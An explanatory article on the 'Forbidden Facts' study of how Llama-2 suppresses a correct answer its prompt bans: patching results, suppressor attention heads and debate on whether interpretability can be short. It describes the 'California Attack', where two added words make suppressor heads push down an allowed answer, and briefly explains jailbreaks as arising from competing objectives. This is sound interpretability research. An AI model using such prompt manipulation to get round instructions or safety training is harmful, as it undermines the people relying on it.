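# "Forbidden Facts": how Llama-2 suppresses a correct answer it has been told not to say

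## The forbidden fact task and the background it needs

Llama-2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. When a prompt tells Llama-2 to complete a fact truthfully but also bans the correct word, the odds of that word fall more than a thousandfold on average across the prompts studied. About 35 of the model's thousand-odd internal parts are enough to produce this fall. These parts work in different and fallible ways, so adding two harmless words to the prompt can make them suppress the wrong word.

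Tony T. Wang, Miles Wang, Kaivalya Hariharan and Nir Shavit reported both results in *Forbidden Facts* in December 2023. Miles Wang is from Harvard, and the others are from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two workshops at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the paper: ATTRIB, on attributing model behaviour, and SoLaR, on socially responsible language modelling. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals which computations produce its behaviour.

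Each prompt in the task consists of a system prompt and a user message. The system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It describes "an obedient assistant who only responds with a single word with no punctuation", calls for truthful answers, and then names one forbidden word. The user's message is an unfinished factual sentence, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of".

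If the system prompt forbids "California", the correct answer, no reply can be both truthful and obedient. "Forbidden Facts" calls this a competing prompt. If the system prompt forbids "Florida" or "floor" instead, the model can truthfully answer "California" without disobeying. These are non-competing prompts. "Florida" is a relevant banned word because it is another state, and "floor" is an irrelevant one. The prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference in the probability of "California" must come from the change of banned word. Below, suppression means the fall in the odds of the correct answer when the prompt bans it.

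*Forbidden Facts* studies a small, measurable case of a larger problem, which is conflict between a model's objectives. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed such conflict as one of two causes of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that a model answers a request its training taught it to refuse. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which the first two objectives conflict with safety. The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training fails to cover inputs that the model can otherwise handle. In their workshop slides for *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues illustrate competing objectives with a request for misinformation. Complying would be helpful but would spread falsehoods, and no one knows how to robustly control which objective prevails.

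The forbidden fact task sets truthfulness against obedience to the ban. Both demands are in the prompt, and nothing harmful is at stake. But the task is simple. The answer is one word, so the conflict plays out in a single prediction and can be measured with a single probability. Other researchers had already studied how models recall facts, so the team could concentrate on the ban. Miles Wang, in a class write-up also titled *Forbidden Facts*, recounts that the team first fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model, to follow instructions but could not get reliable results. Llama-2-7b-chat, the seven-billion-parameter version trained for conversation, did the task well, had public weights and still took little compute to run.

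### From a prompt to a word

Llama-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token starts as a vector (a long list of numbers) called its embedding, which then passes through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so after any layer it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

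Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are the two kinds of unit that write to the stream. An attention head carries information from one position to another. It computes how much to read from each earlier token, multiplies what it reads by fixed matrices, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it writes after reading them. Researchers call the part that governs the writing the OV ("output-value") circuit. An MLP uses only the information at the current position.

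At the last token of the prompt, one more step turns the finished sum into a prediction:

next-word probabilities = softmax( W · LayerNorm( r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ) )

Each r is one component: the initial embedding, the output of one attention head, or the output of one MLP, all at that last position. LayerNorm rescales the summed vector, and the unembedding matrix W converts it into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. Softmax then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. The ban on "California" appears many tokens earlier in the prompt, but it can affect the answer only by changing some of the r terms in this sum. "Forbidden Facts" could therefore start at the output and work backwards.

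### Recall and suppression before *Forbidden Facts*

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how a transformer finds "California", based on two earlier models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. First, early MLPs add many attributes associated with the subject to the vector at its last token ("Bridge"), a process the paper calls enrichment. Next, the relation ("is in the state of") reaches the final token of the sentence. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched vector. Cancelling the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words that the researchers could read from the subject's vector by about 88%.

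Newer models fit this scheme less neatly. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs matter for recall in GPT-type models, but Qwen models store facts more in attention. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, a later relative of Llama-2. They found that the computation on the subject often skipped layers, and that most facts had at least one alternative route to the right answer. The three steps are best read as the account available to Wang and colleagues in 2023.

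The closest precedent for suppression was a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the network predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. The head responds to that prediction by attending to the earlier "love" and lowering the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

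The head suppresses a word that already appears in the text when the model is about to predict it, even without an instruction to avoid the word. In a competing prompt, "California" meets both conditions because it appears in the system prompt and is also the answer. If Llama-2 has a head like this, it would tend to make "California" less likely even in a prompt that recommended the word. Some of the measured suppression could therefore come from a general tendency against repetition and have little to do with the meaning of "not allowed".

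Models seem to acquire that habit only after they have learned to copy. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied public snapshots of Pythia models from throughout training. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Early in training, heads that copy the repeated name push the models towards "John". At that stage, the head in the 160-million-parameter model that will eventually suppress "John" directs less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. That share grows soon afterwards, as the model comes to prefer "Mary".

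### Log-odds

Percentages hide large changes near 0% and 100%. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a word whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The gain is less than one percentage point, but the chance of any other word shrinks by a factor of ten thousand, which requires a large change in the logits. The paper therefore measures everything in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), using base-10 logarithms. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of about 2, while 99.9999% means odds of 999,999 to 1 and log-odds of about 6, so the increase is about 4 units.

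The difference between two log-odds is a log Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The log Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence add. This suits a model whose answer starts out as a sum of contributions, at least to the extent that the contributions act independently.

"Forbidden Facts" also states as a theorem that adding c to one word's logit, with the others unchanged, shifts that word's log-odds by exactly c in natural-log units. If z is the word's logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, softmax gives the word a probability p = eᶻ/(eᶻ + S). The odds p/(1−p) therefore equal eᶻ/S, and their natural logarithm is z − ln S, so adding c to z adds c to the log-odds. Dividing by 2.303 converts the result to base-10 units.

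Lowering a word's logit by 2.303 cuts its odds tenfold, whether its probability began at 60% or at 99.99%. Measured as a difference in probability, the same change would be large in the first case and negligible in the second. The theorem applies to changes in logits, but a head adds a vector to the residual stream. That vector usually changes many words' logits at once, and LayerNorm rescales the sum before the logits are computed, so additivity is only approximate for whole components.

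### The prompts and the size of the effect

The facts come from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues assembled for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to test methods for rewriting individual facts inside a model. Wang and colleagues derived 2,634 prompts from it that met two conditions. First, Llama-2 gave the correct answer with a probability above 50% when the prompt banned some other word, which removes facts the model hasn't learned. Second, banning the correct answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold.

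On the prompts that remain, the ban lowers the base-10 log-odds of the correct answer by 3.055 on average. This divides the odds by roughly 1,100, which is equivalent to lowering the word's logit by about 7 if the other logits stay fixed.

This number is weak evidence of how reliably Llama-2 obeys, because the second filter removed every case in which the ban failed or had only a weak effect. The average fall could not have come out below 2 units, however the model behaved in the discarded cases. The filter suits the paper's purpose, since there is no mechanism to trace when a ban has no effect. Measuring how often Llama-2 gives a forbidden answer would require the discarded cases too.

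The model may still say the word even after a thousandfold fall in the odds. The table applies the average effect to different starting probabilities, so its values are calculated rather than measured.

| Probability of the correct answer, another word banned | Probability after a fall of 3.055 units |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A correct answer that starts at 99.99% probability would still be by far the most likely answer after a ban of average strength. Whether a ban works therefore depends on both how confident the model was at first and how strongly it suppresses the answer.

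Later work on a related task finds this pattern. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", looking at cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers stayed the same under negation, and repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. Llama 3.1 8B did worst. The comparison with Llama-2 is loose because a competing prompt includes the forbidden word, which attention heads can read, while a negated question never mentions "Madrid". Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the filtered average as a success rate.

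When suppression succeeds in *Forbidden Facts*, the model usually answers with the next candidate in its own ranking that is not a near-copy of the banned word. In one case the ranking was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT", "Tennis", and with "Football" banned the model answered "Tennis". The ban evidently lowers foreign and clipped versions of the word along with the word itself. No separate search for a substitute seems necessary, since lowering the leading candidates leaves the next one on top.

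Yoon and colleagues found that when the newer models process negation, attention heads retrieve the original answer less strongly, as simple suppression would predict, but particular MLP neurons also promote a favoured alternative of the right type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. When a model changed its answer, the new one belonged to the same category in 87% to 98% of cases. If the question rules out the favoured answer itself, the models are especially likely to give it anyway.

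## How Llama-2 suppresses the forbidden word

### Patching one component at a time

The final sum that Llama-2-7b-chat turns into an answer has 1,057 terms. One is the initial embedding of the last token, 1,024 come from attention heads (32 layers with 32 heads each), and 32 come from MLPs, one per layer. The embedding can't cause any suppression because all the prompts end with the same token, which has the same embedding each time. Any of the other 1,056 terms may change when the banned word changes from "floor" to "California". Wang and colleagues wanted to find the changes that lower the odds of "California".

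They used a method called first-order patching. The model processes a matched pair of prompts, one competing and one non-competing, and the researchers record every component's output at the last token in both runs. They then take the sum from the non-competing run and replace a single term, say the output of one attention head, with the same head's output from the competing run. The other 1,056 terms stay as they were. The altered sum then goes through the usual final steps, which give a new probability for the correct answer. The resulting change in log-odds is the effect of that head on that pair of prompts. Averaging over the pairs gives each component a score, by which the researchers rank them:

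score of component i = average of [ LO( rᵢ(C) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(N) ) − LO( Σⱼ rⱼ(N) ) ]

C is the competing prompt, N is the matching non-competing prompt, and LO is the log-odds of the correct answer that a given sum produces. Suppose the correct answer has log-odds of 3 (a probability of 99.9%) in the non-competing run and 2.6 after the replacement. The component's score on that pair is then −0.4, so its response to the ban cuts the odds by a factor of 2.5.

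"First-order" means that the replacement affects the answer only directly. In a normal run, changing one layer would alter the inputs of every later layer, and those layers might amplify or counteract the change. Here the later components keep their original outputs. Language models contain backup components that partly take over when a researcher disables another part, which can make an important head look unimportant. Freezing the rest of the sum prevents this. But a head gets a score of zero if it matters only because later components use its output.

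### Thirty-five components

Wang and colleagues next patched components cumulatively, from the strongest suppressor to the weakest. Replacing the top 35 lowered the log-odds as much as replacing all 1,057, which gives the full average effect of the ban. The 35 consist of 28 attention heads and seven MLPs.

In his class write-up, Miles Wang reports that the first 15 components in the ranking produce about 80% of the effect. The scale is logarithmic, and the average fall is 3.055 units. 80% of that fall divides the odds by about 280, and the remaining 20% still divides them by another four.

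More than 35 components respond to the ban. Counting down from the strongest, it takes 35 to account for the whole effect. Replacing the other 1,022 as well must therefore make almost no difference overall, which can happen because their effects cancel. Some components raise the odds of the banned word when the prompt bans it, and weaker suppressors further down the ranking may be offsetting them.

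The researchers nicknamed these opposing parts "Waluigi components" after the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to have a property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. One of the *Copy Suppression* researchers cautioned against the label. That study, by McDougall and colleagues, had found that heads which seemed to favour wrong answers in narrow tests were improving the model's calibration, meaning the match between its probabilities and how often it is right. The promoting components in Llama-2 might likewise only adjust a small probability, for instance by leaving the banned word at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand. A component like that would never make the model say the word. A positive patching score doesn't distinguish this fine adjustment from real opposition to the instruction, so the name implies more than the measurement supports.

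Wang and colleagues found that replacing several components at once has a larger effect than the sum of their separate scores, so the components do not act independently. Part of the reason may be the arithmetic of softmax. The odds of "California" fall when its own logit falls or a rival's rises, and successive increases in a rival's logit compound. For example, say the exponentiated logits of all the other words add up to 100, and "Nevada" contributes 1. A component that multiplies Nevada's contribution by ten raises the total to 109, which lowers the base-10 log-odds of "California" by 0.04. Two such components multiply it by a hundred and raise the total to 199, which lowers the log-odds by 0.30, about eight times as much as one component does. A component that mainly promotes alternatives could therefore rank low by itself but still matter in combination with others.

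### Larger models

In the current version of the paper, the 13-billion-parameter model needs 36 components and the 70-billion-parameter model needs 34. Miles Wang had expected bigger models to need more components for the same task.

Judging those numbers requires the total number of components in each model. The class write-up gives 10,570 for the 70b model, which looks wrong. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which used the same model for other experiments, lists 80 layers with 64 heads each. That makes 5,120 heads, 80 MLPs and one embedding, for a total of 5,201 components. The 10,570 figure is exactly ten times the small model's total of 1,057, so it may come from multiplying that total by the ratio of the parameter counts. For the 13b model, levmckinney's configuration file in *LLaMA-2-13b chat* gives 40 layers, and Mintlify's *Transformer Architecture* gives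 40 heads per layer.

| Model | Layers × heads | All components | Enough for full suppression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 32 × 32 | 1,057 | 35 | 3.3% |
| 13b | 40 × 40 | 1,641 | 36 | 2.2% |
| 70b | 80 × 64 | 5,201 | 34 | 0.7% |

Total suppression was stronger in the 13b model than in the 7b model, and about the same in the 13b and 70b models. Miles Wang suggests that larger models gain additional circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) rather than just enlarging those in smaller models.

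Three models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule. The residual stream also grows, from 4,096 numbers per token in the 7b model to 8,192 in the 70b model, so each of the larger model's components reads and writes a vector twice as long. The larger model's mechanism might therefore not be as easy to describe, even if it has the same number of components.

### What the suppressing heads do

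Attention heads make up 28 of the 35 components, so the researchers focused on them and measured two properties of each head. One was the share of its attention that goes to the banned word. A head computes a vector called a query at the last token and a vector called a key for every token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more the head reads from that token, and the shares add up to 100%.

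The other measurement was a suppression score for the head's OV circuit, which governs what the head writes. The score is negative when reading a word lowers the head's support for that word as the answer, and positive when it raises that support.

The ten strongest suppressor heads give the banned word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for all other heads. Their average suppression score is −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the others. So on average, the top heads attend to the banned word in the system prompt and suppress it.

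Individual heads differ greatly from this average. L18H9 (head 9 in layer 18, both counted from zero) fits the description very well, giving the banned word 57.1% of its attention with a suppression score of −2.5. L31H27, in the last layer, is also one of the 35 heads, but it gives the banned word only 0.04% of its attention and has a score of −0.4. Multiplying attention by score roughly estimates how much a head can suppress the banned word by attending to it directly. The product is almost nine thousand times as large for L18H9 as for L31H27.

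L31H27 must therefore do nearly all of its suppressing in some other way. It is in the last layer, so earlier heads have had many chances to copy information about the ban to other positions in the prompt, and L31H27 could be reading it there. Its suppression score would not capture this, because the score measures only the head's effect on a word that it reads.

L19H13 attends to the banned word more than L31H27 does and suppresses what it reads more strongly, yet L31H27 is among the 35 and L19H13 isn't. A head's patching score depends on everything it reads at the last token, so what L19H13 reads from the rest of the prompt may offset its effect on the banned word. Whatever the reason, the two measurements together aren't enough to predict which heads matter, and someone who used them to search Llama-2 would have wrongly picked L19H13 over L31H27.

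### How a head finds the banned word

A head that suppresses whatever word it attends to helps the model obey a ban only if it attends to the banned word. Wang and colleagues ran four tests to see what makes L18H9 do this.

Two of them concerned enrichment, the information that a token's vector gains as it passes through the layers. The researchers found that earlier layers enrich the banned word's key in a way that draws L18H9's attention to it, so the head does not rely on the word's initial embedding alone. Earlier layers also enrich the query at the last token, which means that the head's attention depends on many earlier components.

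In another test, the researchers paired queries from one run with keys from the other. The prompt in the non-competing run bans "floor", so if its query encoded an instruction to look for "floor", it should match the key of "California" less well than the competing run's query does. According to Miles Wang's write-up, swapping the queries did not change the attention that a key received.

The last test changed the positions of the keys. In these prompts the banned word always comes at the end of the system prompt, so a head could find it by attending to whatever is there. Llama-2 encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside each head, as Mintlify explains, so a researcher can easily change a key's apparent position without changing its content. Doing so didn't affect the attention either. Miles Wang concluded that the model must identify the banned word in some other, perhaps more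 complicated, way.

Suppressor heads attend more to the banned word when it is the correct answer than when it is not. This may be because the query encodes the answer that the model is about to give. The two prompts in a pair ask the same question, so the query would encode "California" in both runs, and the key of "California" would match either query better than the key of "floor" does. Swapping the queries should then change nothing, which fits the swapping test, where it did not matter whether the query came from a competing or a non-competing run.

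This would resemble the copy suppression that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. It is a guess about Llama-2, though, and a simpler explanation could account for part of the difference in attention. Most correct answers in the dataset are names, and "floor" isn't one. A head that attends more to names than to ordinary nouns would attend more to "California" than to "floor", whatever the question. A ban on "Florida" is a fairer comparison because "Florida" is also a name.

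The first version of "Forbidden Facts" went further, claiming that the suppressor heads favour correct answers over all other words. This claim was later withdrawn as an error. The corrected account is that some of these heads suppress anything they attend to, and that a suitable prompt can make them attend to a word it does not ban. Attention to the banned word does rise when that word is the correct answer, but this finding compares one position in the text across different kinds of prompts. It does not show that a head would pick out the correct answer from all the words it could attend to.

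### Changes between versions

The number of components also changed. The class write-up and the workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues both reported 41 for the 7b model. The write-up also reported 37 for the 13b model and 38 for the 70b model. The NeurIPS poster by Wang and colleagues already had 35 instead of 41. The first version of the full paper mixed the two counts, giving a total of 35 but listing 31 heads and 10 MLPs, which add up to 41. The current version lists 28 heads and seven MLPs, which add up to 35.

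The difference of six components matters less than it seems. In the analysis that counted 41, the last 26 together accounted for about a fifth of the effect, so each lowered the odds by only about 5% on average. With contributions this small, slight changes in measurement can move the cut-off by several places. The concentration of the effect in a few dozen components appears in every version and is a more reliable result than the exact count.

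The team used TransformerLens, an open-source library that converts published models into a form whose internal values researchers can record and edit. Late in the project, the researchers discovered that the conversion of Llama-2 was faulty. The converted models still wrote coherent text, so the fault was not apparent from their answers, but their logits differed significantly from those of the original models. Rerunning the experiments with corrected code gave essentially the same results. The fault might explain the change from 41 to 35, but that is only a guess. Version 3.0 of the library keeps a model's original weights by default, and the resulting logits match those of the published model.

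### What the method leaves out

First-order patching finds the components that write the suppression directly into the final sum, but not the earlier ones that determine what those components suppress. L18H9's score leaves out any effect it has by changing the inputs to the thirteen layers after it. Similarly, the scores of earlier components leave out what they contribute to L18H9's query and key. Somewhere in the earlier layers, Llama-2 combines the words "not allowed to say" with the word that follows, but the ranking of 1,057 components does not show where.

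The correct answer appears in the system prompt only when it is banned, so the scores also include any general tendency to suppress repeated words. Patching from a prompt that mentions "California" without forbidding it could separate this tendency from the effect of the ban.

The seven MLPs remain almost entirely unexplained. The researchers set them aside because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering MLPs. Miles Wang also says that heads and MLPs may be the wrong units for describing the mechanism, in which case a list of the most important ones would not match how the computation is actually divided. Wang and colleagues studied the attention heads most closely, but could not fully reverse-engineer any of them.

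## How two innocent words break the suppression, and what that says about interpretability

### The California Attack

Some suppressor heads lower the odds of any word they attend to, so they cause errors whenever they attend to a word that the prompt has not banned. To find such words, Wang and colleagues searched for the tokens that each head attends to most. They found that one head, L27H29, attends to "California" even when a different word is forbidden.

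"Forbidden Facts" then uses a non-competing prompt that asks which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and forbids the word "floor". Llama-2-7b-chat answers "California" with a probability of 96.3%. Adding two words to the system prompt, so that it describes "an obedient assistant from California", lowers that probability to 17.7%, even though "California" is still correct and only "floor" is forbidden. The model's most likely answer becomes "San Francisco", which is not a state.

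"San Francisco" was already the model's second most likely answer before the change, so the attack has the same effect as a real ban. The researchers named it the California Attack. They found the attack striking because mentioning a word in a prompt usually makes a language model more likely to repeat that word.

This harmless mention of "California" lowers the word's log-odds by about two-thirds of the average drop that a real ban causes for the correct answer. The general tendency against repeating words could therefore explain much of the suppression. However, the prompt still forbids "floor", and that instruction may be activating the suppressor heads.

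### Undoing the damage

To find out which components were responsible, the researchers replaced component outputs in the attacked run with those from the run without "from California". The table gives the resulting probabilities, and the log-odds and recovered shares are calculated from them.

| Components restored | Probability of "California" | Log-odds (base 10) | Share of the loss recovered |
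|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | −0.67 | 0% |
| Strongest suppressor head | 37.3% | −0.23 | 21% |
| Three strongest suppressor heads | 59.9% | 0.17 | 40% |
| The same three heads and four MLPs | 94.3% | 1.22 | 91% |
| No attack | 96.3% | 1.42 | 100% |

The attack lowers the base-10 log-odds of "California" by 2.08, which divides its odds by about 120. Restoring a single attention head makes "California" the top answer again, although this recovers only a fifth of that drop.

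About half of the recovery comes with the four MLPs, which the team did not analyse. Heads that attend to the wrong word therefore directly explain less than half of the attack. Heads must still contribute to the rest, because only they can bring information about "from California" to the MLPs at the last token. Nobody has traced which heads do this.

These shares also depend on the order in which the components were restored. The components interact, so restoring the MLPs first might have given them a larger or smaller share.

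### Where the attack works

The same two words work on the 13-billion-parameter model, with a different result. "California" starts at 93.91%, and after the change the top answer is "Sure thing!", at 47.52%. That reply breaks the one-word rule and doesn't name a state, so the suppression of "California" may not fully explain the result. The researchers found other attacks of this kind. For the sentence "The 45th President of the United States was", describing the model as an assistant "to Trump" was enough.

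The results are sensitive to small details. On Replicate, a service that hosts models, the California Attack made the 7b model answer "Bay" instead of "San Francisco". When the forbidden word was changed from "floor" to "cat", the model answered "San Francisco" again. The researchers suspected that the service assembled the prompt slightly differently, but they could not reproduce its behaviour on their own machines.

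The team found no such attack on Llama-2-70b-chat, ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, but this is only weak evidence that the larger models lack the fault. The original attack came from a detailed manual study of attention heads in the 7b model, and the team did not study these three models' internals closely. The ChatGPT models were closed, and the 70b model was awkward to run with the available tools. For the 70b model, they only tried variations on prompts that had worked before.

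### The argument that no short explanation exists

Wang and colleagues drew a pessimistic lesson about interpretability from these results. Their argument starts with how simple the rule is. A programmer could implement it in a line or two of code by finding the forbidden word and setting its probability to zero. Llama-2 instead uses about 35 dissimilar components, some of which respond to words that aren't forbidden.

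A faithful explanation must match what the model does, so it must cover these errors and when they occur. If the errors follow no simple pattern, no short explanation can be faithful. If that is true even for a ban on one word, it may be extremely difficult to understand advanced systems well enough to guarantee their behaviour.

The argument assumes that a simple rule should have a simple mechanism. A reader of the team's online summary questioned this, suggesting that Llama-2 has probably seen few games like this one and may be using mechanisms it learned for subtler constraints, such as avoiding certain words in certain settings while still making sense. Some of the apparent mess, like the suppression of near-synonyms, would then be useful elsewhere. One of the researchers replied that most of what people ask of language models is unnatural in this way. That makes the mess important in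 practice, though not surprising.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names the assumption that Wang and colleagues doubt. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise. According to the paper, the field implicitly depends on this conjecture.

### Computational irreducibility

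The team suggested that word suppression in Llama-2 may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to predict its behaviour is to simulate it in full. The term comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule based on the states of neighbouring cells. To find the thousandth row of an irreducible automaton, you have to compute the 999 rows before it.

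Irreducibility is very hard to prove, because the proof must rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. The researchers compared the task to computing Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can compute it in general. They therefore offered irreducibility as a conjecture, and advised researchers to be ready to change problems or methods when progress stalls.

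The comparison with cellular automata is somewhat misleading. An automaton's rule can fit on one line, even when predicting its behavior takes many steps. Llama-2 produces a word in a fixed and fairly small number of steps, but its full description is a list of seven billion numbers. The argument about word suppression is that no short description exists, and a system can lack a short description without being irreducible in Wolfram's sense.

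Complex models may not have perfect short descriptions. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This is close to true by definition if a model's complexity means the length of its shortest exact description, because an explanation that was right about every input would itself be an exact description. The practical questions are how often a short explanation fails and on which inputs.

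### Does the attack show understanding or its limits?

Another reader thought the California Attack was evidence against irreducibility. The researchers had looked inside the model, found a faulty heuristic and used it to predict an error that nobody had seen before, which this reader considered successful understanding.

One of the researchers agreed, if "understanding" means predicting some non-trivial parts of a model's behaviour. But the researcher had in mind a much stricter standard, an account that fits into 100 pages and always predicts the most likely next word. The attack works on some prompts and fails on others, and the researcher did not believe that the rule for when it works would fit into 100 pages.

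An adversarial example can't establish this by itself. The California Attack would always work on a program that suppresses the forbidden word and any state named in the first sentence, yet that short description of the program is complete. The attack shows that Llama-2 doesn't follow the simple rule, but the true rule might be only slightly longer. The pessimistic view would have better support if repeated attempts to amend the rule each fixed a few cases and left many more unexplained.

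*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a short explanation that predicts adversarial examples. The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. One model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested. They found that one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and another turns this average into a yes-or-no decision.

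This account implies that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and that stray open brackets in a comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct, and the dilution attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. The bracket counter is a faulty heuristic, like the suppressor heads, but a few sentences can explain how it works and when it fails. The researchers' description does leave out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons in the full circuit, though.

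The California Attack works only erratically, which is better evidence for the pessimistic view than the fact that it works at all. But some of the inconsistency may come from how the researchers define success. They count an attack as successful when another answer overtakes the correct one, so a small change in log-odds can decide the outcome. In the original example, restoring one head shifts the log-odds by only 0.44 and reverses the result. The underlying fall in log-odds could vary quite regularly from prompt to prompt while the top answer seems to change at random.

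A fairer test would run the attack on many prompts and try to predict, from what is known about the heads, how much it weakens the suppression each time. Accurate predictions would support the view that the attack was a success. If the predictions stayed poor after serious effort, there would be a much stronger case that the suppression needs a very long explanation.

### Is Llama-2 just a weak model?

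Wang and colleagues gave two reasons why their pessimistic conclusion might not follow. One is that Llama-2 may be messy because it is not very capable, in which case stronger models could have simpler mechanisms. In the paper, they present the California Attack as evidence for this possibility, but in their online discussion they used it as evidence for irreducibility. The number of components doesn't settle which reading is right, because the 70b model needs about as many as the 7b model and nobody knows whether its components are easier to explain.

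Evidence from a stronger model is mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLPs with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influence each other on a given prompt. Features that work across several languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, which suggests that representations become more general as models improve.

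The mechanisms were still complicated, though. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for fairly simple prompts. This is close to what Wang and colleagues had feared, though in a much more capable model.

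Small networks can be hard to explain too. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that the researchers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters, but could not fully explain its 95.3% accuracy.

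They designed a tidier network by hand for the same task. It reaches 99%, but it uses 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the trained network. Some of the trained network's messiness may therefore come from fitting a solution into too few neurons, as the weak-model explanation would suggest.

ARC also tests whether an explanation saves computation. Researchers estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, then compare the result with an estimate from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation for each. For a ten-parameter network, reasoning from the weights gives the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, while random testing would need tens of thousands of runs. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random testing on the 432-parameter network.

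In practice, this resembles irreducibility, because an explanation that does worse than random testing saves no work over running the model. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described the target as surprisingly difficult to reach.

### Are heads and MLPs the wrong units?

The researchers' other reason for hope is that they may have divided the model into the wrong parts, or in their words used the wrong "basis". Their analogy is a Haskell program whose machine code someone translates into C++. The translation could be correct in every detail and still hide how the original program was organised. Similarly, a simple computation in Llama-2 might be spread over many heads, each of which also does other work. Anyone studying one head at a time would then see a collection of dissimilar parts, much like the 28 heads in the suppression circuit.

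The most direct support comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire. It splits a model's weights into simple pieces that can cross the boundaries between heads. The pieces add up to the original weights, and only a few should matter for any one input. The method tests this by removing the supposedly irrelevant pieces in various combinations, including some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and checking that the output hardly changes.

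In the attention layers, this produced pieces that spanned several heads and had interpretable roles. The team also used what it had learned to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons. Attention heads were not the natural units, at least for this model. But the model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest Llama-2, and nobody has shown that the same method would make the suppression circuit simpler.

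The sparse models also show how much the units matter. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. But they trained new models to get these circuits, so a model like Llama-2 may not contain such tidy units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

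Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have had some early success in linking sparse models to existing ones, but they accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Better units for MLPs would still leave part of the California Attack unexplained. The attack exploits heads that mistakenly attend to "California". The method that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku takes the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can trace the effects of that attention but not its cause.

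### Understanding as a means

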